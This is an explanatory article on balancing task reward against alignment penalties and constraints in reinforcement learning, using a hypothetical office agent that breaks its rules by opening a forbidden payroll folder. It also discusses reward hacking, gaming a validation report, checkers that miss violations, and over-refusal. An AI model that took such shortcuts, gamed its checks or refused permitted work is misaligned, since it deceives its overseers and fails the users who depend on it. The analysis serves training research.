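# Trade-offs between task performance and alignment objectives during reinforcement learning training

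## Background: two objectives in one training run

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule grades the outcome, and the training procedure makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Researchers use it on video games and simulated robots, and developers use it on the language models behind chat assistants and software agents. Those developers usually have two objectives. They want the model to do its job well, and they want it to act safely, honestly and within its rules. Training for both objectives adjusts the same parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so a change that helps with one can hurt the other.

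### An office agent and its rewards

For example, a manager might ask a language model working as an office agent for last quarter's travel expenses. The agent can search shared folders, open spreadsheets, write to colleagues and submit a report. It has permission to read the finance folder. Its instructions forbid opening the payroll folder, but a configuration mistake gives it access, and that folder contains a single, well-organized spreadsheet with nearly all the information the manager wants.

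At each step, the agent is in some state (the request plus everything it has read so far) and takes an action. Its policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, because it outputs probabilities for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. An episode is one attempt, from request to report. At the end, a checker gives the task reward, the score for doing the primary job, which might be 1 if the figures are right and 0 if they are wrong.

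The return is the total reward over an episode. In the notation of Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, r is a reward and γ a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

If the office agent receives a single reward at the end and there is no discount, its return is just that 1 or 0. Chat training can be even simpler. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In each episode, the model received one prompt, gave one response and got one score. The score came from a reward model, a second model that had learned which responses people prefer from human rankings.

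A return of 1 may only mean that the request was easy, so training uses the advantage, which is the difference between the score of an action or answer and the average score expected in that situation. If the agent gets a given kind of request right 40% of the time, a success has an advantage of 0.6 and a failure has an advantage of −0.4. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The learning curve plots average return against the amount of training.

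The checker's score of 1 or 0 does not depend on which folder the agent opened. A compliant run (one that keeps the stated rules) and a violating run (one that breaks at least one of them) both earn 1 if their figures are correct. If the payroll shortcut succeeds more often than the honest search, training on the task reward alone will make the shortcut more common. Developers therefore add an alignment term to training, which is any reward, penalty or constraint intended to make behaviour safe, honest or rule-abiding.

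### PPO, GRPO and the KL penalty

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the method known as PPO. It collects a batch of episodes with the current policy and estimates the advantage of each action with the help of a value function, which learns to predict the return from each state. Then it takes several steps of adjustment on the same batch. Left unchecked, repeated steps can push the policy far enough to wreck it, so PPO tracks the ratio ρ between an action's new and old probability and maximises

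$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where A is the advantage and ε is typically 0.2. Suppose that opening the finance folder had a probability of 0.50 and a positive advantage. The objective stops rising once the probability reaches 0.60, and any further increase has to wait for a fresh batch. On seven simulated robot tasks, with three seeds (random starting points) for each, the clipped version averaged 0.82 on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 the best result. Without clipping the average was −0.39, because the policy for one of the robots ended up far worse than random.

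Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does away with the value function. The model answers the same prompt many times (64 in that work), and the method scores each answer against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If one of four attempts at the expense report succeeds, its advantage is about 1.73 and each failure's is about −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the task objective. The rest of the update is PPO's clipped step. The method uses less memory than PPO because the trainer has to hold two copies of the model instead of three, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

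Clipping limits a single update, but many small updates can still move a model a long way. The KL penalty discourages this longer drift. It compares the model with a frozen reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models give to the same text, and a coefficient sets how heavily it is penalized. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted the penalty from the reward to stop the model from over-exploiting errors in the reward model. GRPO puts it directly into the objective, with a coefficient of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a study of early chat assistants at Anthropic, used 0.001 and suspected that even this was unnecessary. *Implicit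 Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves the penalty out. Because the penalty holds a model near its starting point, it helps alignment only to the extent that the starting point was compliant.

### Four ways to add an alignment term

The most direct way is a weighted reward. The developer scores the behaviour, multiplies that score by a weight w, and adds the result to the task reward. For example, an office agent might lose w whenever it opens the payroll folder. If one of four attempts succeeds honestly, one succeeds through payroll and two fail honestly, the rewards are 1, 1 − w, 0 and 0. With w = 0.5, the violating attempt is still above the group's average, so GRPO makes it more likely and makes the honest failures less likely. The violation falls below average only when w is above 2/3. If a later group has one success through payroll and three honest successes, any positive weight puts the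 violation below average. Because GRPO divides by the spread of the group, a weight of 0.1 then discourages the violation as strongly as a weight of 10. So the effect of a fixed weight changes during training as the agent gets better at the task.

With a constraint, the developer does not have to set an exchange rate between finished work and broken rules. The developer instead defines a cost, which counts unsafe events, and a limit on its average. Training then seeks the highest return among policies that respect the limit. The constraint can still allow some violations. A limit of 0.01 payroll openings per episode, for example, allows an average of one per hundred episodes. Training usually enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the cost that it raises when the agent exceeds the limit and lowers when it does not. The same choice between a constraint and a penalty arose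 when Schulman and colleagues wanted to limit the size of each policy update. An earlier method had used a hard constraint because no single penalty coefficient worked well across problems, or even throughout one problem. Schulman and colleagues also tried a penalty whose coefficient doubled when updates overshot a target size by 50% and halved when they undershot it by a similar factor. Its best score was 0.74, only slightly above the 0.72 of the best fixed penalty.

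Developers can also leave the scoring alone and change the share of training data in which the rule applies. The office agent might face more or fewer requests in which the shortcut is tempting. Bai and colleagues collected separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Early on, many of their models answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, advising users to seek therapy at the slightest sign of displeasure. This behavior is closely related to over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests. They explained that a flat refusal is easy to learn and already scores very well on harmlessness, whereas helpfulness takes much longer to learn. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

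The same team tested both shares and weights on the reward models. A reward model trained on only one kind of judgement did much worse than chance on the other kind, a clear sign that the two objectives conflict. The conflict was weaker in larger models. When the team raised the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

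Finally, developers can train on the alignment term in a separate stage. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, starts with an assistant trained only for helpfulness, using human feedback, and then trains it for harmlessness. A developer could also reverse the order, teaching the office agent its permissions before training it on expense reports. With separate stages, the developer doesn't have to choose a weight between the two rewards, but the later stage may undo part of the earlier one.

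Real training runs often combine these routes. The best outcomes any combination can reach lie on the Pareto frontier, where neither objective can improve without the other getting worse.

### Learning speed, final performance and stability

Learning speed is how much training a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers measure it from the learning curve, either as the number of steps to a threshold or as the average return over the whole run. They measure final performance at the end of training, as the average return over the last episodes or, for language models, as the score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions).

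Learning speed and final performance can rank methods differently. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with two other methods, ACER and A2C, on 49 Atari video games. PPO won 30 games and ACER 18 when scored by average reward over all of training, which favours fast learners. When scored by average reward over the last 100 episodes, ACER won 28 and PPO 19. Evidence that an alignment term slows learning therefore doesn't show how well the model performs at the end of training. With two objectives, a curve of the combined reward can also rise either because the agent finishes more reports or because it opens payroll less often. Telling these apart requires separate curves for task reward and violations.

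Training is unstable when its curve jumps about or collapses, or when results differ widely from seed to seed. Researchers measure instability by the spread across seeds and the depth of the dips. Bai and colleagues stopped several runs early because they became unstable, and found that smaller models were generally harder to keep stable. A smooth curve can also be misleading. They split their human judgements in half, trained one reward model on each half, and used the first to train the assistant and the second only to check it. The two reward models agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that the first gave higher scores, probably because the assistant had begun to exploit that model's errors. This is a mild form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

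The other meaning is that behaviour persists, either in situations that training did not cover or through later training on something else. One can test this by moving the office agent to a company with different folders, or training it for a month on sales forecasts, and then counting the violations again. Ouyang and colleagues reported an encouraging early result on new situations. InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although more than 96% of its training prompts were in English and few concerned code. They showed this with selected examples and did not quantify it.

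*DeepSeekMath* shows that later training can erode a skill learned earlier. A small model trained on code solved 25.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. After a second stage of training on mathematics, it solved 12.2%, no better than before it had trained on code. Mixing code and mathematics in one stage raised the HumanEval score to 29.3%, but the resulting model scored 17.6% on a test of school mathematics, against 21.9% for the model trained in two stages. All of this training was ordinary text prediction, and experiments would be needed to find out whether rule-keeping fades in the same way as coding skill. Still, a developer who teaches a model permissions first and office work second has reason to check.

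### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, which some papers call the safety tax, is the task performance lost because of alignment training. The term originally had a wider meaning. In *Current work in AI alignment*, Christiano (2020) used it for whatever is given up by insisting on aligned systems. The *Alignment Tax* reference entry on the discussion forum LessWrong counts developer time and extra computing power along with lost performance. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, one of the researchers behind InstructGPT, divided the tax into a performance tax, a development tax and a tax in time before release. He proposed measuring the performance tax by the extra computing power an aligned model needs to match the unaligned model. If the aligned model must always produce two answers and keep the better one to do so, the tax is 100%.

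In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) measured how task performance changed under an alignment intervention that involved no reinforcement learning. They placed 14 model conversations, in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate, before every query. This made small models markedly worse and the two largest somewhat better on two tests of Python programming. It slightly lowered performance at every model size on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

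InstructGPT, published in March 2022, is the best-known case of an alignment tax from reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their training lowered scores relative to GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension benchmarks (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, which asks for the sensible continuation of a short text, and on translation from French. They tried two remedies. Raising the KL coefficient cut the reward substantially and never fully restored the SQuAD and DROP scores. Mixing in updates on text from GPT-3's original training worked better. It made the declines smaller on every dataset and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, with little reduction in human preference, but reading-comprehension and translation scores stayed below GPT-3's.

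A month later Bai and colleagues reported nearly the opposite. Asked whether alignment training compromises a model's abilities, they answered "an almost-categorical no" for large models. Their two largest models improved on every language benchmark they tried except TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, while small models suffered what they called severe alignment taxes. They cautioned that the small models may have been learning from unsuitable material, because the human judgements all concerned text from models of about the largest size. The gains were also modest. On programming, giving the original model a few worked examples in its prompt worked slightly better than reinforcement learning.

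These two results conflict less than they seem to. InstructGPT lost ground on four benchmarks, and the Anthropic team's language tests included only one of them, HellaSwag. InstructGPT's loss on HellaSwag disappeared once OpenAI mixed pretraining text into the training. Both papers describe chat models from 2022, and neither establishes the size of the alignment tax for current models.

The Anthropic result led to an argument that the tax can be negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, posted on LessWrong in September 2024, cites training on human feedback as an example, since every leading laboratory had adopted it to improve performance. One commenter objected that such training rewards helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the helpfulness part may account for all of the gain while refusals still reduce performance. The objection is fair, and it affects how to measure the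 tax. Comparing an aligned model with a raw one credits alignment with everything else the training taught. A cleaner comparison is with a model that had the same training without the alignment term.

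## Theory: what weights, penalties and constraints can achieve

A measured alignment tax does not show whether a better training method could have avoided it. Weighting the two objectives differently might have preserved more task performance, or the objectives might conflict so much that no method could. Theorists study this question by assuming that training finds the best policy for its objective, then working out which outcomes each kind of objective can produce.

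### Weighted sums and the Pareto frontier

Let R be a policy's average task reward and C its average number of violations. With a weighted reward, training maximises

$$R - wC$$

where w is the weight. Suppose that the office agent handles a dozen requests a day, earns 1 for each correct report, and has only three policies to choose from. Policy A opens the payroll folder whenever that helps, and earns 10 with 8 violations. Policy B opens it only for the hardest requests, and earns 7 with 4 violations. Policy C never opens it and earns 6.

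| Policy | Task reward | Violations | Score at w = 0.25 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

B outscores C only when w is below 0.25, and it outscores A only when w is above 0.75. No weight meets both conditions, so B is never the best policy. The best policy is A when w is below 0.5 and C when w is above 0.5.

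B is still a sensible compromise. Under the standard definition, used in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), one policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one, and a policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it. None of A, B and C dominates another, so all three are on the frontier. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a mine owner in the same position. One site yields only the first mineral, another only the second, and a third yields both in smaller amounts. The owner may prefer the third site because it serves clients with different interests, even if no pair of prices would make it the most valuable.

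The weight is therefore a poor way to adjust a model's behavior gradually. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 changes nothing, while raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 removes all eight violations and four of the ten reports. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) points out a similar problem for language models. A user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may choose weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and still get a model that doesn't behave as they intended. The paper also proves that a small set of trained models can come close to the best weighted score for every possible weighting, which could spare developers a long search. But two models with nearly the same score can behave very differently. At w = 0.5, for example, A and C both score 6 but differ by eight violations a day.

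Other scoring rules, such as Tchebycheff scalarisation, can select B. This rule takes each objective's shortfall from its best achievable value, multiplies it by a weight, and minimises the largest result. The best achievable values here are 10 reports and no violations. With a weight of 0.6 on missing reports and 0.4 on violations, the largest weighted shortfall is 3.2 for A, 2.4 for C and 1.8 for B, so the rule selects B. Qiu and colleagues prove that it can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, even when policies may not randomise, but their algorithms for it work only for policies that may. Standard reinforcement learning also relies on the score being a sum of rewards over steps, and this combined score is not.

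### What randomising adds

The agent could also flip a coin each morning and follow A or C for the day. On average, it would earn 8 reports with 4 violations. B earns one fewer report with the same number of violations, so the mixture dominates B.

The same trick works for any two policies. If the agent follows one with probability p and the other otherwise, its average reward and average violations both lie the same fraction of the way between those of the two policies. Every point on the straight line between two achievable outcomes is therefore achievable, so the set of achievable outcomes is convex. Qiu and colleagues prove that when there are finitely many states and actions, this set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and a finite number of corners. Deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, can achieve every corner, according to *How to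 Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024).

Qiu and colleagues show that if policies may randomise, the solutions to the weighted sum for all positive weights on the two objectives together make up the whole Pareto frontier. The weight on violations, w, has to be positive because at w = 0 a careless policy with 10 reports and 12 violations would tie with A.

Still, a developer cannot use the weight to choose a point between A and C. At w = 0.5, A, C and every mixture of the two are optimal, so a developer who sets that weight hoping for four violations a day may get eight or none. At any other weight, the mixture that gives four is not optimal. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports the same pattern for a broad class of problems. A corner is always among the best policies for a weighted sum, and reaching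 the points on an edge between two corners requires randomising, though in no more than one state.

Gaps remain wherever choosing between policies at random is unacceptable. The *Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* gives the example of a policy that chooses a patient's treatment. Alternating can sometimes replace random choice. In another of the survey's examples, three actions earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two objectives. Switching between the first two at every step earns more on both objectives than always choosing the third, if the discount factor is above 0.5. An office agent could likewise follow A on odd days and C on even days, if it had access to the date.

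Language models normally sample each token from their predicted probabilities, so they can in principle implement a mixture of policies. They cannot do so if the developer sets the deployed model to always pick the most probable token, and a small model may be unable to represent the mixture at all. Averaging the parameters of two policies is different from averaging their behaviour, and the network with averaged parameters may behave like neither policy.

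### Constraints and the Lagrange multiplier

A developer who wants at most four violations a day can state that directly. A Markov decision process is the formal model behind reinforcement learning. Besides states, actions, rewards and a discount factor, it specifies a starting distribution and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. In the notation of Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the problem with one cost is

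$$\max_\pi\ J^R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J^C(\pi)\le d$$

where J^R is the expected return of policy π, J^C its expected cost and d the cost limit.

Much of the theory discounts the cost along with the reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 100 counts about 37% as much as one at the start, so a limit on discounted cost is not a limit on the number of violations. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) instead develops methods for limits on the long-run average cost, which suit an agent that runs without a fixed end.

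A constraint also treats all outcomes below the limit as equally safe. Spoor and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that safety requirements typically saturate, meaning that once a system meets the threshold, further reductions make it no safer. This fits a speed limit better than a limit on unauthorized access to a payroll folder, where every access can do harm.

The usual way to solve the problem is to turn the constraint into a price. The Lagrangian is

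$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J^R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J^C(\pi)-d\big)$$

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which is never negative. For a fixed λ this is a weighted reward plus a constant, and ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise it. The highest value that any policy achieves at a given λ is the dual function, D(λ). It can never be below the best constrained return, because a policy that respects the limit has a cost of at most d and the added term cannot lower its score. Each λ therefore gives an upper bound, and the dual problem is to find the lowest one.

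With a limit of 4 violations, the Lagrangian is 10 − 4λ for policy A, 7 for B and 6 + 4λ for C. For any λ ≥ 0, the largest of these values is an upper bound on the reward achievable within the limit. The bound is 9 at λ = 0.25 (from A) and at λ = 0.75 (from C), and its minimum is 8, at λ = 0.5. The even mix of A and C also earns 8 and exactly meets the limit, so the minimum bound is achievable. If the agent could not randomise, the best it could do within the limit would be B's 7. The dual solution would still be 8, and the difference of 1 is called a duality gap.

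*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes the multiplier as the sensitivity of the objective to the limit. Raising the limit from 4 violations to 5 lets the agent follow A 62.5% of the time instead of 50%, and its reward rises from 8 to 8.5. This gain of 0.5 per extra violation allowed is the multiplier, and also the slope of the line from C to A. On a curved frontier, the multiplier depends on the limit. A slightly stricter limit greatly reduces return where the frontier is steep, as Spoor and colleagues note, but barely reduces it where the frontier is flat.

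*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the duality gap disappears under fairly mild conditions. Rewards and costs must be bounded, the agent must be free to use any policy, including randomised ones, and some policy must stay strictly within every limit (Slater's condition). The result was not obvious, because return is a non-convex function of the policy.

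The proof generalizes the coin-flip argument. It describes each policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time that the agent spends on each combination of state and action. Reward and cost are averages weighted by these shares, and an older theorem shows that the set of achievable shares is convex. A problem that is difficult to solve over policies therefore becomes linear when written in terms of shares.

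Slater's condition fails when the limit is zero violations, which many developers would want, because no policy can have fewer than zero. The theorem then doesn't apply. In the small example, a suitable multiplier still exists, since any multiplier above 0.5 selects C and the dual value equals C's reward of 6. The theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists for each new problem.

The theorem also covers all conceivable policies, while a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting loss. Let ε be the largest error with which the network reproduces any policy's action probabilities in any state. The value of the dual problem is then below the true optimum by at most

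$$\big(B_0+\lambda B\big)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where B₀ and B bound the reward and cost per step, γ is the discount factor, and λ is the multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. With both bounds at 1, a multiplier of 0.5, an error of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the loss is at most 1.5, in a problem where returns can reach 100. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains a language model to write database queries with GRPO and multipliers, gives a similar result for its setting. There too the gap depends mainly on how well the network can represent policies.

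Zero duality gap means that the dual problem has the right value, but not necessarily that its solution is the right policy. At λ = 0.5 the Lagrangian is 8 for A, C and every mixture of them, so the learner is indifferent between eight violations a day and none. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem using an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return.

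An agent that flips a fair coin at every step spends a third of its time in each place, which solves the task. No fixed weighting makes this policy the only optimal one. If both regions are worth less than the base, the agent returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there. If one region is worth more than both other places, the agent stays in it forever. If all three are worth the same, every policy is optimal.

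They make the current multipliers an input to the policy and keep updating them after training. The agent then switches between policies as its shortfalls build up, and its long-run averages meet the requirements. The office agent, for example, would behave like A for a while, then like C, then like A again. This would satisfy an average limit, but the agent's behaviour would not be stable. Ordinary training adjusts the multiplier in the same step-by-step way, and Agnihotri notes that such methods often oscillate or satisfy their constraints only weakly.

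### How large a fixed penalty must be

If the goal is no violations at all, a developer can charge a fixed penalty λ for any run that contains one. Suppose that the best compliant run earns V_c and the best violating run earns V_s. The penalty leaves V_c unchanged and lowers the other to V_s − λ, so compliance is the better choice exactly when

$$\lambda > V_s - V_c$$

The two tie at equality. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, derives this threshold for language-model agents and trains them with a penalty of 1.

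In the three-policy example, treating each day as one run, the fixed penalty has to exceed 4, the difference between A and C. A penalty per violation only has to exceed 0.5, because A incurs it eight times. If an agent opens payroll by accident at nine in the morning, the fixed penalty no longer discourages it from opening payroll again that day, but the per-violation penalty does.

When success is uncertain, the minimum penalty depends on average rewards and therefore on the agent's skill. If the payroll shortcut works 90% of the time and honest search works 40% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 0.5. If the agent improves until honest search works 80% of the time, any penalty above 0.1 is enough. A penalty of 0.3 would be large enough for a skilled agent but too small for the same agent early in training, when its habits are still forming.

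Imperfect detection raises the threshold. If a checker catches a violation with probability p, the average penalty is only pλ, and the condition becomes

$$\lambda > \frac{V_s - V_c}{p}$$

For a gap of 0.5, a checker that catches a quarter of violations requires a penalty above 2, and one that catches a twentieth requires a penalty above 10. No penalty deters a violation that the checker never catches. If the agent can break the rule in several ways, the penalty must be large enough to deter each one, and the violation that gains the most does not always need the largest penalty. For example, a violation that gains 0.5 and is caught 50% of the time needs a penalty above 1, while one that gains only 0.1 but is caught 2% of the time needs a penalty above 5.

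If the checker raises false alarms, a very large penalty λ can lead the agent to refuse every request. Suppose the checker flags 5% of honest runs, and refusing earns 0 and never triggers an alarm. Honest search then earns 0.4 − 0.05λ on average. With a 25% detection rate, the shortcut earns 0.9 − 0.25λ, so honest search is best for penalties between 2.5 and 8, and refusing is best above 8. With a 10% detection rate, the shortcut earns 0.9 − 0.1λ and honest search is never best, so the agent cheats when the penalty is below 9 and refuses when it is above 9. Getting honest work then requires a better checker or a more skilled agent.

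### The optimum under a KL penalty

Language-model training often includes a KL penalty, which changes the picture because it rewards staying close to the reference model. Let r(y) be the task reward of answer y, s(y) its safety reward, w the weight on safety and β the KL coefficient. Training maximises the average of r + ws minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The best policy then gives each answer the probability

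$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)+w\,s(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where π_ref(y) is the answer's probability under the reference model and Z is the constant that makes all the probabilities add up to 1.

The derivation is short. Moving the rewards inside the logarithm of the KL divergence turns the whole objective into

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

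The policy affects only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*. Replacing the penalty with a hard limit on the divergence gives a solution of similar form, according to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024).

Suppose that the office agent has two possible answers to a request. One uses payroll, with a task reward of 1 and a safety reward of −1. The other is honest but less complete, with a task reward of 0.8 and a safety reward of 0. The reference model gives the payroll answer 90% of the time. The formula yields these shares of payroll answers after training:

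| KL coefficient β | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 87% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 98.5% | 31% | below 0.01% |
| 0.04 | 99.9% | 0.5% | below 0.01% |

Without a KL penalty, any weight above 0.2 would eliminate the payroll answer, but with β = 1, even a weight of 2 leaves it in the majority. A weight of 0.5 with β = 0.1 reduces it more than a weight of 2 with β = 1. The strength of the safety reward depends on the ratio w/β, so comparing the weights of two training runs means little unless their KL coefficients are also known. GRPO complicates the comparison further because it divides the rewards by each group's spread before the coefficient applies.

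The KL penalty also removes the jump between A and C. If the three policies are three possible answers, the reference model assigns each the same probability, and β is 1, then at w = 0.4 the trained model produces A 59% of the time and C 26%. At w = 0.6 these figures are reversed. At w = 0.5 it produces A and C 42% of the time each and B 16%, for an average of exactly 4 violations and a reward of about 7.84, which is 0.16 less than the even mix of A and C earns. The best policy is now unique at every multiplier.

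*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) builds a training method on this property. It proves that the KL-penalised problem has zero duality gap when some policy strictly satisfies the limits. The dual function also has an explicit formula, so the method can find the best multiplier first and then train the model once, instead of alternating between the two. The bound on the dual function's curvature grows as β shrinks, so average safety can change more abruptly with the multiplier, as it does at the jump from A to C. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) extends the setting to several rewards, using fixed weights for objectives that can be traded off and multipliers for those with limits.

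In the formula, the exponential of the summed rewards is a product of exponentials, so a developer can train on the task reward first and the safety reward afterwards and reach the same policy as by training on both together. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) uses this result and notes that either order works. In the simplest version, the second stage has to use the model from the first stage as its reference, with the same β, and both stages have to reach their exact optimum. Under those conditions, the later stage cannot undo the earlier one because the KL penalty keeps the model close to the first-stage policy, a protection that is missing if the second stage has no such penalty.

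### A geometric account of the alignment tax

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, derives a frontier between safety and capability from a model's internal representations. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called a representation. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in the space of representations, v, and each capability to another, c, which is the direction in which a small change improves the score on that capability fastest. Alignment training shifts the representation, and the KL penalty limits the length of the shift to a budget B. The safety gain ΔS is the part of the shift along v, and the capability change ΔC is the part along c.

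If α is the angle between the two directions, the greatest possible safety gain for a given capability change is

$$\Delta S=\Delta C\cos\alpha+\sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2-\Delta C^2}$$

The proof needs only the plane that contains both directions, because the part of a shift outside that plane affects neither score. Within the plane, the allowed shifts fill a disc, and plotting safety against capability turns the disc into an ellipse. Young also proves that every point on this frontier is achievable by some shift.

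The alignment tax rate, τ, measures how much of the safety direction lies within the space that the capability directions span. With a single capability it is cos²α. If training must leave all the capabilities unchanged, the largest possible safety gain is

$$B\sqrt{1-\tau}$$

A developer can get 99.5% of the maximum safety gain without reducing task performance when the tax rate is 0.01, and can still get half of it when the rate is 0.75.

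Young's tax rate measures how closely safety and capability are linked, but because it is a squared quantity, it is the same whether the two directions agree or oppose each other. Young interprets a rate of 1 to mean that any safety gain requires a loss of capability, which does not follow from the definitions. With a budget of 1, the shift that maximises safety raises capability by 0.5 at an angle of 60° and lowers it by 0.5 at 120°, yet both cases have a tax rate of 0.25 and a free safety gain of 0.87. Predicting a loss requires the angle itself. Young also proposes ranking abilities by tax rate before training to predict which will suffer most, but an ability with a high rate might be the one that improves most.

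The theory also predicts how the tax changes with model size. Models appear to store more features than they have dimensions, so unrelated features overlap slightly. Young divides the tax rate into an irreducible part, which comes from the structure of the data, and a packing residual, which comes from this overlap. If the overlapping features point in random directions, the residual is about m/d, where m is the number of capabilities that overlap with safety only by accident and d is the dimension of the representation. For 100 such capabilities and 4,096 dimensions, the residual is about 0.024, and doubling d halves it. It does not shrink if m grows in proportion to d. Young expects the tax on arithmetic and translation to fade with size, and the tax on persuasive writing and chemistry to level off above zero, because those skills draw on the same knowledge as manipulation and dangerous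 synthesis. These predictions are untested, and Young proposes checking them by measuring the tax rates across a family of models of different sizes.

One of the theorems is too strong as stated. According to the theorem, if a capability helps one of two safety objectives (such as harmlessness and helpfulness) and hurts the other, holding that capability fixed always eases the conflict between them. The proof divides a number by something smaller than 1 and assumes the result is larger, which is false when the number is negative. For example, if the two objectives have a correlation of −0.8 with each other, and correlations of 0.5 and −0.1 with the capability, holding the capability fixed worsens the conflict, changing the correlation between the objectives to −0.87. The theorem holds for objectives that mostly agree but can fail for those that are strongly opposed.

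These results depend on assumptions that Young sets out, including that safety and capability behave like straight directions. They describe only small changes around the original model, and larger ones may rotate those directions. They also concern average behaviour over many inputs, so they do not cover an attacker who searches for the worst one. Young shows that several published findings fit the theory but does not count them as evidence, since other models with an adjustable degree of conflict would fit them equally well.

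### What the theory leaves out

These results describe averages that a developer can only estimate. Qiu and colleagues prove that, for their method, the number of episodes needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many episodes. Rare violations are especially hard to measure. An agent that breaks a rule in 2% of episodes, twice the permitted 1%, has a 13% chance of showing no violations in 100 episodes, in which case training would lower the multiplier when it should raise it.

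Training also falls short of the optimum. Paternain and colleagues tested their theorem on a grid where an agent had to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal. A constraint required it to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they used an exact shortest-path algorithm to find the best policy for each multiplier, the duality gap effectively vanished. When they replaced the algorithm with a single step of policy adjustment, the gap shrank more slowly, although the agent still learned to use the safe bridge. With a very coarse representation of the grid, the agent could not learn a successful policy. They add that most networks in use output only the mean of a distribution of actions, and sometimes its variance, so the assumption that a network can represent almost any policy often fails.

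The penalty threshold has a similar weakness. It determines which policy is best but doesn't ensure that training finds it. If all four of GRPO's sampled attempts at an expense report open payroll and succeed, each earns 1 − λ and every advantage is zero, even if λ is 100. The agent can't learn to avoid payroll until it happens to sample an attempt that doesn't open it.

Finally, the theory assumes that the reward signals are correct. Young acknowledges that the geometry does not show whether the chosen safety direction captures what people mean by safety. In some of Shen's tasks, the score comes from a validation report that the agent can improve without doing the repair. The KL formula shows how much damage such an error can do. Suppose a faulty reward model overrates the payroll answer by 0.6 when the safety weight is 0.5. The share of payroll answers then rises from 87% to 92% with β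 = 1, and from 0.5% to 99.99% with β = 0.04.

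## Simulated robots: safety limits, returns and learning curves

Most tests of the Lagrange multiplier use simulated robots. The simulator counts every unsafe event, and runs take little enough compute to repeat with many seeds, so researchers can measure how far real training falls short of the theory.

### The Safety Gymnasium tasks

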